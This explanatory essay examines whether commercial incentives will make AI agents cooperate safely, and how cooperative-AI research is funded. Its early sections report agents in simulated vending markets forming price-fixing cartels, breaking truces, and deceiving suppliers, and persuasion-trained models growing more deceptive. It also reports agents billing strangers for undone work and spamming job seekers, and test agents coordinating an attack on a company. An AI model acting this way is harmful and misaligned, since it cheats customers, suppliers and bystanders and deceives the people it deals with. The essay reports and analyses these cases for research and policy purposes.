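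Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, watches for open price agreements in a simulated business. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a vending machine business to run for a simulated year and scores the model on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers.

Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models did, and was also worse at running a business. In five later runs described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 went ahead with its plan after describing it as "technically collusion".

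In a test that summer, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its rivals' customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed price floors. It also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi.

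Customers benefit when agents break promises like these. A method that let agents make binding commitments would help honest traders, but it would also make cartels more stable. Anyone who funds such a method therefore has to consider which agreements it should not enforce.

The newest results are better for shoppers. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Sol also won three of the four Arena games.

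Four games are too few to show that the problem has gone away. Still, if developers did train their models to avoid cartels, concern about the law, their reputation or the public is a more plausible reason than demand from the businesses that use the models. Demand is an unlikely reason because those businesses would profit from high prices.

### Training a model to win customers

The simulated second-hand market suggested that a model trained on whatever closes the most sales could learn to cheat. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales, votes and attention on social media. For the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote competing sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who each chose a pitch and explained why.

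El and Zou tried two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the customers' explanations. The election task used candidates' biographies and the social media task used news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

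These are the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's share of wins against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points. The other columns give the share of messages with harmful content before and after training:

| Task and harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: gain | Llama: harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
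| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, and also in nine of ten with rejection fine-tuning. The models had been instructed to be truthful. One trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

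Most of the increases were small. The study's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. With text feedback, Llama's sales gain was 5.9 points, and the 14% rise means about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40% while the success of its sales pitches barely improved, so lying can't be the main reason that trained models won.

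El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the persuasion worked on humans too. But neither the people nor the simulated customers received a product, so they couldn't punish a false claim as buyers in a real market can, by returning a watch case that turned out not to be silicone, leaving a bad review or no longer buying from the shop.

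Such corrections are much weaker for politics and news. Someone who reads a false death toll may never learn the truth, and a false claim about a candidate can affect people who never saw it. Those people aren't the developer's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

### Harm to people who never entered the market

Agents can also harm people who have nothing to do with the business they run. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer, told them to make as much money as possible, and let them run for 72 hours. A Qwen 3.8 agent billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Another agent collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. In all, the agents sent 2,797 spam emails, earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200 to run.

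A customer would soon drop these agents for losing money. An agent that earned $5,000 by sending the same emails would be a much better product but would annoy just as many people. Financial trouble may add to the harm. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) found that agents running failing simulated businesses often chose harmful ways to recover their losses.

Outsiders can also suffer when agents cooperate without a commercial goal. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face, as the evaluation organisation METR reported in August.

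### Could everyone have an agent?

The strongest reply in favour of the market is that third parties lack a say only because representing them has been too expensive. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because the people affected have to find each other, agree on terms and check that everyone keeps the bargain.

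Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make these costs very small. In one of his examples, a family with an asthmatic child sets a price for diesel trucks that enter their street. A delivery company's agent pays the price or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents clear the road without charge. A law can't easily distinguish these trips, but agents with information about what each trip is worth could.

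If this worked, B(own), the benefit to a vendor's own customers, would account for harm to third parties. People would pay for agents that protected them from factories and trucks, and vendors would compete to supply these agents.

Something similar already happens on the web. Shahidi and colleagues describe a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages, so agents pay for the traffic they cause. This case is easy because each website has one owner, who can refuse entry to an agent that doesn't pay.

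### A factory and 10,000 neighbours

Krier also imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents, whose agents form a bargaining group almost instantly. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the emissions would cost the residents an average of $30 each a year, or $300,000 in total, and a filter that prevents them costs $200,000 a year. With the filter, the factory and the residents together would be $100,000 a year better off.

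If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay for the filter, at $20 each. But a resident can *free ride* by not paying, which saves $20 and brings the same clean air if the others cover the cost. An agent that serves only this resident should therefore refuse to pay, and if every resident's agent refuses, nobody buys the filter.

Agents could sign a contract under which each pays only if all the others do. Refusing would cost a typical resident $10, because they would lose $30 of clean air to save $20. But a single resident who doesn't mind the smoke could stop the deal. If the contract needs only 9,000 people to pay about $22 each, as many as 1,000 can get the clean air without paying, and every agent has a reason to try to be one of them.

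Faster bargaining doesn't remove this difficulty. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that, under fairly general conditions, the chance that a group will pay for something like the filter falls towards zero as the group grows. Their result applies when people can refuse to take part and nobody else knows what the benefit is worth to them. Residents could avoid the problem by giving up their right to refuse, which is roughly what they do when they pay taxes.

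Now suppose the residents have a right to clean air and the filter costs $400,000. If the factory instead paid the residents $350,000 to accept the pollution, both sides would be better off. But if all 10,000 residents must agree, each can demand more than their share, which is called *holding out*. If everyone asks for $41 instead of $30, the total is $410,000 and the factory buys the filter.

Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each resident privately enters the smallest payment they would accept, and software turns these numbers into one offer to the factory. Everyone receives the same payment, so a resident who exaggerates only makes the deal more likely to fail.

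This works well if the residents are alike. Suppose that 100 of them have asthma and would lose $1,020 each, while the other 9,900 would lose $20 each. The average is still $30. An equal payment that satisfied everyone would have to be $1,020 each, or $10.2 million in total, so the factory would refuse. If the club accepted $40 each on everyone's behalf, each person with asthma would end up $980 worse off, and their agents would have good reason to enter an enormous number to stop the deal. Paying each person what they claim to lose would compensate them fully, but it would reward exaggeration again.

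Krier also suggests charging people a fee based on the price they claim, to make exaggerating expensive. With a 5% fee, an honest person with asthma would pay $51 and a typical neighbour would pay $1. The people the deal harms most would therefore pay the most, unless somebody checked their medical records and exempted them.

Who pays also depends on who starts with the right. The factory pays for the $200,000 filter if residents have a right to clean air, and the residents pay if they don't. Krier accepts this, and also that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the money. He leaves starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. He also wants the state to enforce contracts, ensure that poor people have agents, and ban some dangers outright, such as releasing a pathogen, because nobody should be able to buy permission to cause them.

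The case of the two price-setting firms shows how much these rights matter. The firms' high prices cost customers $39 a period and gained the firms $23. Customers' agents could offer the firms $30 a period to compete, which would leave both sides better off. But the customers would be paying not to be overcharged, and other sellers would learn that they could get similar payments by keeping prices high. The agents would also need to know the competitive price, which the sellers would have no reason to tell them.

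### Markets that someone has to design

Shahidi and colleagues share Krier's view that agents will make bargaining much easier, but they don't conclude that bargaining will settle harms to others, and they warn that agents can create new ones. For example, a job applicant benefits from having an agent send hundreds of tailored applications, but if everyone does this, employers can no longer find the right candidate. Some of the effort of applying was useful because it showed that the applicant wanted the job. Shahidi and colleagues therefore want economists to design markets that restore such signals, perhaps by charging a small fee for each application.

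Tomašev and colleagues go further, arguing that people should deliberately design the economy of agents rather than let it emerge by accident, as they expect it to. They expect it to be huge and closely connected to the human economy. Their proposals include auctions that allocate resources fairly, credentials that agents can verify, and "mission economies" that direct agents' work towards a public goal. They also suggest giving agents their own currency, so that a sudden crash among agents wouldn't immediately spread to people's savings.

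This is a good reply to the claim that easy bargaining is enough, but creating a well-designed market raises the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how closely the two economies are connected. A company that isolated its agents would lose business, while everyone would share the extra safety. So a well-designed market is rather like the filter, in that someone still has to make people contribute to it.

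### Can the law create the missing demand?

Laws can make someone inside the deal pay for harm to outsiders. In the earlier example with invented numbers, preventing rare breakdowns would have cost the vendor $2 million and earned it only $0.75 million, though it was worth $45 million a year to third parties. If courts made the vendor's customers pay for this damage, the customers would pay more for prevention. The vendor would cover its cost once victims recovered about 9% of their losses, so liability can work even if most victims never sue.

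Competition law, the oldest of these tools, bars rivals in the United States and the European Union from agreeing on prices, but it generally lets a firm watch a rival's price and keep its own high. An agent that proposes a price floor by message, as the vending agents did, creates evidence of an agreement. Customers also paid more in Fish and colleagues' experiment, but the agents there never made an agreement.

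Lawmakers have begun to extend these rules. Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It has also banned forcing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. New York has banned software that helps landlords coordinate rents. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues). None of this clearly covers two independent agents that arrive at high prices without contact.

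Rules on *liability*, which decide who pays for damage, are also changing. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted autonomously. The European Union's new product liability directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, to software and its updates. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a bystander can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as an inflated price. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

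Insurance could give customers a reason to care about an accident they will probably never have, by charging them for the risk every year. An insurer that expected one $5 million accident a year for every thousand customers would charge each an annual premium of at least $5,000, and could charge less for agents that passed a good safety test. Some insurers, such as the startup AIUC, link cover for AI agents to an audit. Others are moving away from covering AI, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general business policies that exclude damage from generative AI. Companies also have little reason to insure against harm that no court would make them pay for.

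### Have firms changed their agents?

The clearest change involves older software. In November 2025, RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, agreed in a proposed settlement with the US Justice Department to stop using competitors' recent private data to set rents. It did so under legal threat, after years of complaints from tenants.

Public evidence is much thinner for agents that run on language models. The September vending results fit the idea that developers have become more careful about price-fixing, but they don't show that the law was the reason. Legal pressure can also make companies more secretive. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice against publicly disclosing anything about pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors. That advice may be sensible for each company, but it makes checking what the agents do harder for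 outsiders.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why all these incentives may be too weak. Developers and regulators, like customers, may be unable to judge how safe a complex system is. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are spread so widely that no victim can prove which company caused them, and future generations can't sue anyone. Regulators may be slow, and companies can move to countries with weaker rules.

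Competition adds to the problem, because a company that releases its product sooner by testing less puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, even if all of them would prefer to test properly. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings a real advantage, which they admit isn't always true. They also note that employees and investors care about more than profit, so a model of purely selfish companies is pessimistic.

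They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, don't race to skip safety tests. They answer that regulation, liability and customers' expectations have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies themselves. A similar rule for pricing agents could require a firm to test them in a simulated market before they set real prices. Fish and colleagues' experiment shows that such a test is possible, but also that a few words in the instructions can change the result. The firm would therefore have to test the instructions it uses, and retest whenever it changed them.

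## Is cooperative AI still neglected once commercial work is counted?

A funder that wants to avoid paying for work companies would do anyway has to predict what companies will do. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published such predictions for ten areas of AI research. He scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. Enough has happened since to check some of his predictions.

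### A forecast from 2020

Critch wanted to prevent disasters on the scale of human extinction. He had spent two years on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a research agenda he wrote with David Krueger. Most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, deals with one person and one system. Critch thought such research wouldn't be enough once many people's systems dealt with each other.

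These are some of his scores out of 10, which he called "entirely subjective":

| Research area | Helps prevent disaster | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together and rewards them for their results. Side-effect minimisation is research on how to stop a system from doing damage while it pursues its task. Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and companies responsible for what their systems do.

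Critch expected companies to pay for robustness because they can't sell products that fail when conditions change. He also expected multi-agent learning to keep growing, and thought it would mostly help companies deploy "fleets of rapidly interacting machines". But he doubted that the field would become more civic-minded as it grew, unless arguments like his changed it. A neglect score of zero would therefore mean only that plenty of people worked on multi-agent learning, whether or not their work met society's needs. He made an exception for research that helps separately trained agents cooperate while they compete, since it could prevent conflicts that hurt bystanders. Even this research could help machines cooperate in ways that harm people.

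Work on side effects and accountability depends on what Critch calls *governance demand*, meaning social and political pressure on companies rather than demand from their customers. He expected this pressure to be weak where several systems cause harm together, because the law is better suited to harm with one responsible party.

Critch's forecast for multi-agent work looks accurate so far. Companies sell teams of agents and train models to work in them, although they mostly use language models that he couldn't have tested in 2020. His point about the law also fits the pricing agents that kept prices high without making an illegal agreement. He may have been too pessimistic about civic-mindedness, since Anthropic now studies conflicts between its own agents and DeepMind has published work on the dangers of large networks of agents. But he allowed for arguments to change the field, so he wasn't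 clearly wrong about this.

Critch also argued that research can create demand for itself. If a method for preventing some harm is ten years away, companies can say that a rule against the harm would be impossible to follow. They can't say this as easily once researchers have shown that the method works. A grant that made a law or professional standard feasible could therefore be useful even if no customer would ever pay for the result.

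### Are agents so different from people?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed with part of this in a later online exchange with Critch. He accepted that better cooperation would help people deal with many dangers, including those from AI, but he expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to be very similar to coordination among humans. He therefore thought that improving existing institutions and studying in detail how people fail to coordinate now would usually be worth more than multi-agent learning. He also thought that Critch's disaster stories would mostly end well if each system properly served its own principal.

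Critch replied that companies will release a system once it is reliable enough to benefit its own users, which is a lower standard than society needs. His earlier article shows how large the gap can be. If agents perform a risky operation a million times, being even 55% sure that none of these causes a disaster requires being about 99.99994% sure that each one is safe. A customer who sees a few hundred operations can't tell that level of safety from 99.99%.

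Much of the evidence since then supports Christiano's view. The measures that made agents behave well in simulated markets and games, such as refunds and contracts, are old human inventions. Someone convinced by this might give less money to AI researchers and more to economists and lawyers.

However, agents differ from people in ways that matter for these measures. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, points out in its research agenda for a 2026 funding call that people can copy, modify, delete and inspect agents. A developer whose agent has a bad reputation can start a thousand copies with clean records. But inspection could help. An agent might leave a smaller program to carry out a promise, and the counterparty could check that program's code, so that neither side needs a court.

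Christiano's argument also assumes that the agents are reasonably aligned. The agents that promised one phone to several buyers failed at an ordinary part of their job, which vendors have good reason to fix. The three agents that sabotaged each other's translations are a harder case, because each was pursuing its own task. But their principals might not have wanted sabotage, so it is unclear whether better alignment would have prevented it.

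### A cheaper way to train cooperation

In a short 2021 article, Dafoe and colleagues promoted multi-agent reinforcement learning as a way to make AI systems cooperate with each other. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought this plausible but suggested it might be better to train a large language model on text and then fine-tune it to be cooperative using human judgments. Shah worked at DeepMind but was giving his personal view.

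He was right about the starting point, since the agents in recent experiments and products are mostly language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants also shifted from agents that learn in simulated worlds to agents that can talk. But developers combine the rest of his suggestion with reinforcement learning, which they use in part to train agents to work under a lead agent. And people's ratings of how helpful an answer was to them don't measure whether it was fair to a counterparty they never met.

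If fine-tuning on the right judgments works, it could make cooperative skills cheap enough for vendors to develop without grants. A charity might then achieve more by paying for a public collection of such judgments than by designing new training methods.

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk £74,344 for a project that comes close to testing this. The project examines how models acquire unintended goals such as spite, including whether a model that sees more examples of behaviour that fits a goal is more likely to acquire that goal during later reinforcement learning. Shah's suggestion becomes more promising if the early examples have a lasting effect, but if reinforcement learning overrides them, developers would have to change that training too.

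### How one charity decides what companies won't fund

The Cooperative AI Foundation started with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic organisation formerly called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (EA Forum, *Cooperative AI Foundation*, 2025). The Foundation seeks improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support.

In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that it is unlikely to fund research aimed at "results or patents that would be commercially valuable", since such work can usually attract other money. It also gives lower priority to work on agents that all share one goal, because it believes the most important failures happen when agents have different objectives. Both preferences direct money away from research on teams of agents with a single principal, where the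 commercial incentive is strongest.

The Foundation also wants what it calls *differential progress*, meaning faster progress on skills that make people better off in many settings than on skills that agents could equally use to deceive or threaten. This aim is sensible but hard to apply, because so many cooperative skills have both uses.

Commercial value is an imperfect test of whether companies will do the work. A shared commitment method, for example, may be commercially valuable but go undeveloped because each vendor is waiting for the others to adopt it. Conversely, DeepMind and other companies have paid for some basic research with no obvious product. A better test is whether anyone who could pay for the work would recover enough of its value to justify paying.

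The grants themselves mostly pass this stricter test. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists its first 12, and later announcements add more. Eight of them appear below, with a judgment of whether a company would have funded the same research:

| Research and recipient | Grant | Would a company have paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting quickly to unfamiliar partners (New York University) | $150,974 | Probably. Customers will want agents that can work with strangers' agents. |
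| Measuring how language models negotiate and deceive (Washington and Berkeley) | $450,000 | In part. Vendors test negotiation but gain little by publishing how well a model deceives. |
| How a leader, such as the designer of a market, can promote cooperation (Harvard) | $140,000 | In part. A platform could profit, but so could its rivals. |
| Standard measures of cooperation between competing agents (Michigan) | $347,424 | Unlikely. Buyers would gain more than any one vendor. |
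| Game theory for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation (Carnegie Mellon) | $500,000 | Unlikely. The benefits are distant and widely spread. |
| How self-interested agents develop norms for sharing resources (Washington) | $293,574 | Unlikely. Nobody owns the resources that such norms protect. |
| Supporting negotiators in humanitarian crises (Harvard) | $213,707 | Unlikely. The people who need help most can't pay. |
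| Risks to peace from interacting agents (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute) | 373,000 kronor (about $38,000) | No. Diplomats are not a market for this. |

Only about 7% of the money in this sample went to research that a company would probably have funded, though a different sample of eight grants would give a different figure. Whether a company would have funded a project also depends on the date. The study of negotiation and deception began in 2023, when agents built on language models were new and few companies had reason to test how they bargained. Companies now run such tests themselves, but the grant may still have been a good decision.

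### Was the shortage one of money or of people?

In its strategy for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) wrote that "only a tiny fraction" of AI research capacity went into interactions between AI systems, but it gave no number. Yet according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), the foundation awarded less than half of its grant budget that year, funding three proposals for about £660,000 in total. Most applications were outside its scope, and reviewers asked for changes to all the successful ones.

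So good proposals were scarcer than money, at least by the Foundation's standards. The field could still have been neglected. Few people may have known how to write a good proposal because hardly anyone had paid them to learn. But another million pounds for the same programme might have gone unspent, while the same sum for training researchers could have helped.

The shortage has since eased. The Cooperative AI Foundation received so many strong proposals in its first round of 2025 that it postponed the next. Applications for its PhD fellowships have also risen. It chose 16 fellows from 150 applicants in 2024 (Tilli, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, 2025) and 14 from 240 for 2026 (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026).

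Fellows who start in 2027 will get less money. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no longer covers tuition or living costs. The Foundation may expect universities to pay for these students anyway, which would suggest the field is less neglected, or it may want to support more students.

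### The new money of 2026

Funders offered much larger sums in 2026. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced a joint fund of up to $10 million, supported by Google's charitable arm, to address dangers that arise when agents from many different organisations interact. ARIA is the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The funders expect market forces to solve some of these problems and want to fund work on the others. They planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026.

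The money would cover ten grants at the $1 million maximum, or about 33 of $300,000. Companies can join a project but can't lead one. Reviewers consider whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes a commercial solution unlikely, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. This is a better test than commercial value, because a commitment method that every vendor wants but none will build alone could still qualify.

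The funders' full rules, reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI, also exclude product development, solutions that need one principal to control all the agents, and work that mainly makes agents better at cooperating without a clear safety purpose. They exclude training an agent to be more cooperative if the researchers test it only alone or in pairs, so Shah's suggestion would qualify only if someone tested the resulting agents in larger groups. Tools that help humans cooperate with each other are outside the scope too, so the call does little for the kind of work that Christiano preferred.

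ARIA's own programme, Scaling Trust, is about six times as large. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it has nearly £50 million for research and infrastructure that let agents coordinate securely. The first teams include one at Cambridge that works on cryptographic trust and another that designs protocols for agents automatically. ARIA will test the resulting tools and agents against attacks in an open competition. The programme puts public money into commitment, which payment companies have mostly not worked on. But it also covers robotics and manufacturing data, so not all of it counts as work on cooperation.

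Other funders cover parts of the field. The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million for AI safety in general, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a Toronto project on how sanctions can regulate groups of language-model agents. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites work on security between agents and gives priority to practical projects. *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute made 20 grants of up to £200,000 to protect infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. Adding these sums would greatly overstate the field's funding, since most of the general safety money goes to other work and ARIA may pay its share of the joint call from its existing programme.

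The main cooperative AI charity awarded about £660,000 in 2024, but the field now has access to tens of millions. Anyone who still calls the field neglected should specify which part they mean.

### Why would DeepMind pay for research outside its products?

Google DeepMind writes in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone" and that interactions between agents are becoming complex faster than safety research can keep up. It also wants a varied group of independent researchers so that safety standards are transparent.

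DeepMind's participation in shared research supports the view that ordinary product development leaves gaps in cooperative AI. DeepMind can test its own agents against each other, but it can't easily test them against a rival's unreleased agents, and the rival may not trust a test that DeepMind designed. A university can work with both companies. Any resulting safety method would also benefit companies that had paid nothing for it, so DeepMind has reason to share the cost.

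But it also shows that a developer will sometimes help fill those gaps, so a charity shouldn't assume that companies will contribute nothing. Under the definition used so far, DeepMind's contribution is dedicated research, since it isn't meant to improve a particular product. DeepMind might never have made it, though, if Google didn't expect to make money from agents.

DeepMind may have other motives, such as meeting researchers it could hire or influencing standards before regulators write them. The announcements give only a combined total, so DeepMind's share could be small. Its judgment also isn't fully independent of the Foundation's, since two Foundation trustees, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work at DeepMind.

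### Too late, in secret or too soon

Even if companies eventually develop a skill, they may do so too late. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that commercial incentives can delay or prevent the benefits of AI when an application would create a public good. For agents, delay is especially harmful in technical standards. In its published agenda, Schmidt Sciences states that protocols for agents tend to put usefulness ahead of security. It already considers replacing the most established protocols less promising, and asks researchers to test and strengthen them instead. The best time to fund alternatives to those protocols has probably passed.

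Companies may also solve a problem and keep the solution secret. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some vendor will find a way to prevent a certain breakdown, but that vendor has a fifth of the market and doesn't share its method. A given customer has only an 18% chance of benefiting. The loss is greater for skills that both sides need. If a fifth of agents can use a secret commitment method and agents meet at random, both sides have it in just 4% of dealings.

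Secrecy makes it harder for funders to know what companies are already doing. Critch and Christiano dropped one part of their argument because non-disclosure agreements covered much of the relevant information about companies' plans. The Foundation can partly get around this through its trustees at DeepMind and an adviser at OpenAI, though they presumably have to keep their employers' secrets. ARIA makes the work it funds open source by default, which avoids adding to the problem. Companies do publish some of what they learn. Microsoft released its simulated market, and Anthropic has described embarrassing failures in its own tests.

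The opposite danger is that grants speed up what companies were going to build anyway. Critch worried that progress in aligning AI systems with their users would bring powerful products to market sooner and leave less time to agree on rules. Research on adapting to unfamiliar partners could have this effect by helping vendors release agents that deal with strangers before anyone knows how large numbers of them behave together. Christiano accepted that better cooperation can make future problems arrive sooner, but he expected it to help people deal with them too.

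Companies can gain knowledge by hiring researchers, even when they don't get it from published papers. Akbir Khan, for example, received £10,000 from the Foundation while at University College London to study how an agent can influence the way others learn. He now works at Anthropic. His move may well make Anthropic's agents safer, but a grant to a university can also end up as a subsidy to a developer that might otherwise have paid to train the person itself.

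### What is a grant worth?

A simple estimate of a grant's value is

*q* × (1 − *p*) × *V* − *K* − *H*.

Here *V* is what the skill would be worth to society over some period, *p* is the chance that others would develop and share it in time without the grant, and *q* is the chance that the grant leads to a method companies use. *K* is the cost of the grant, and *H* is the expected harm from speeding up something dangerous.

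In the earlier example with invented numbers, closing more deals was worth $20 million a year and preventing rare breakdowns was worth $50 million a year, or $100 million and $250 million over five years. Suppose a $2 million grant for either skill has an even chance of success. Suppose also that, without a grant, companies are 95% likely to develop the deal-closing skill but only 10% likely to develop the skill of preventing breakdowns.

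| | Closing more deals | Preventing breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Value over five years (*V*) | $100m | $250m |
| Chance it happens anyway (*p*) | 95% | 10% |
| Expected benefit of the grant | 0.5 × 0.05 × $100m = $2.5m | 0.5 × 0.9 × $250m = $112.5m |
| After the $2m cost | $0.5m | $110.5m |

The grant to prevent breakdowns does 45 times as much good, before costs, as the deal-closing grant. Most of this difference comes from *p*, since the skill itself is worth only two and a half times as much. Harm of just over $500,000 would also be enough to make the deal-closing grant a mistake.

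This comparison slightly undervalues the deal-closing grant, which could bring the skill forward even if companies would have developed it later. With the same even chance of success, a six-month head start would add about $4.75 million to the value of that grant and $1.25 million to the value of the other, because companies are so unlikely to do the other grant's work themselves. The ratio between the two grants' values would fall from 45 to about 16.

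But a 50% chance of success is probably far too optimistic for rare breakdowns. They are hard to study, and a vendor may ignore a remedy that is free to obtain but expensive to run. In the invented example, preventing breakdowns earns the vendor $0.75 million a year, so it would adopt a remedy that costs less than that to run. A more expensive one would need the backing of a law or an insurer. But even with a chance of success of only about one in 90, the grant for preventing breakdowns would do as much good as the grant for closing deals.

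The least certain number in such an estimate is usually *p*, and it can change while a project is running. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the joint call, funds large projects one year at a time and bases each renewal partly on progress. It could also check each year whether a company has published the same result and, if so, redirect the money.
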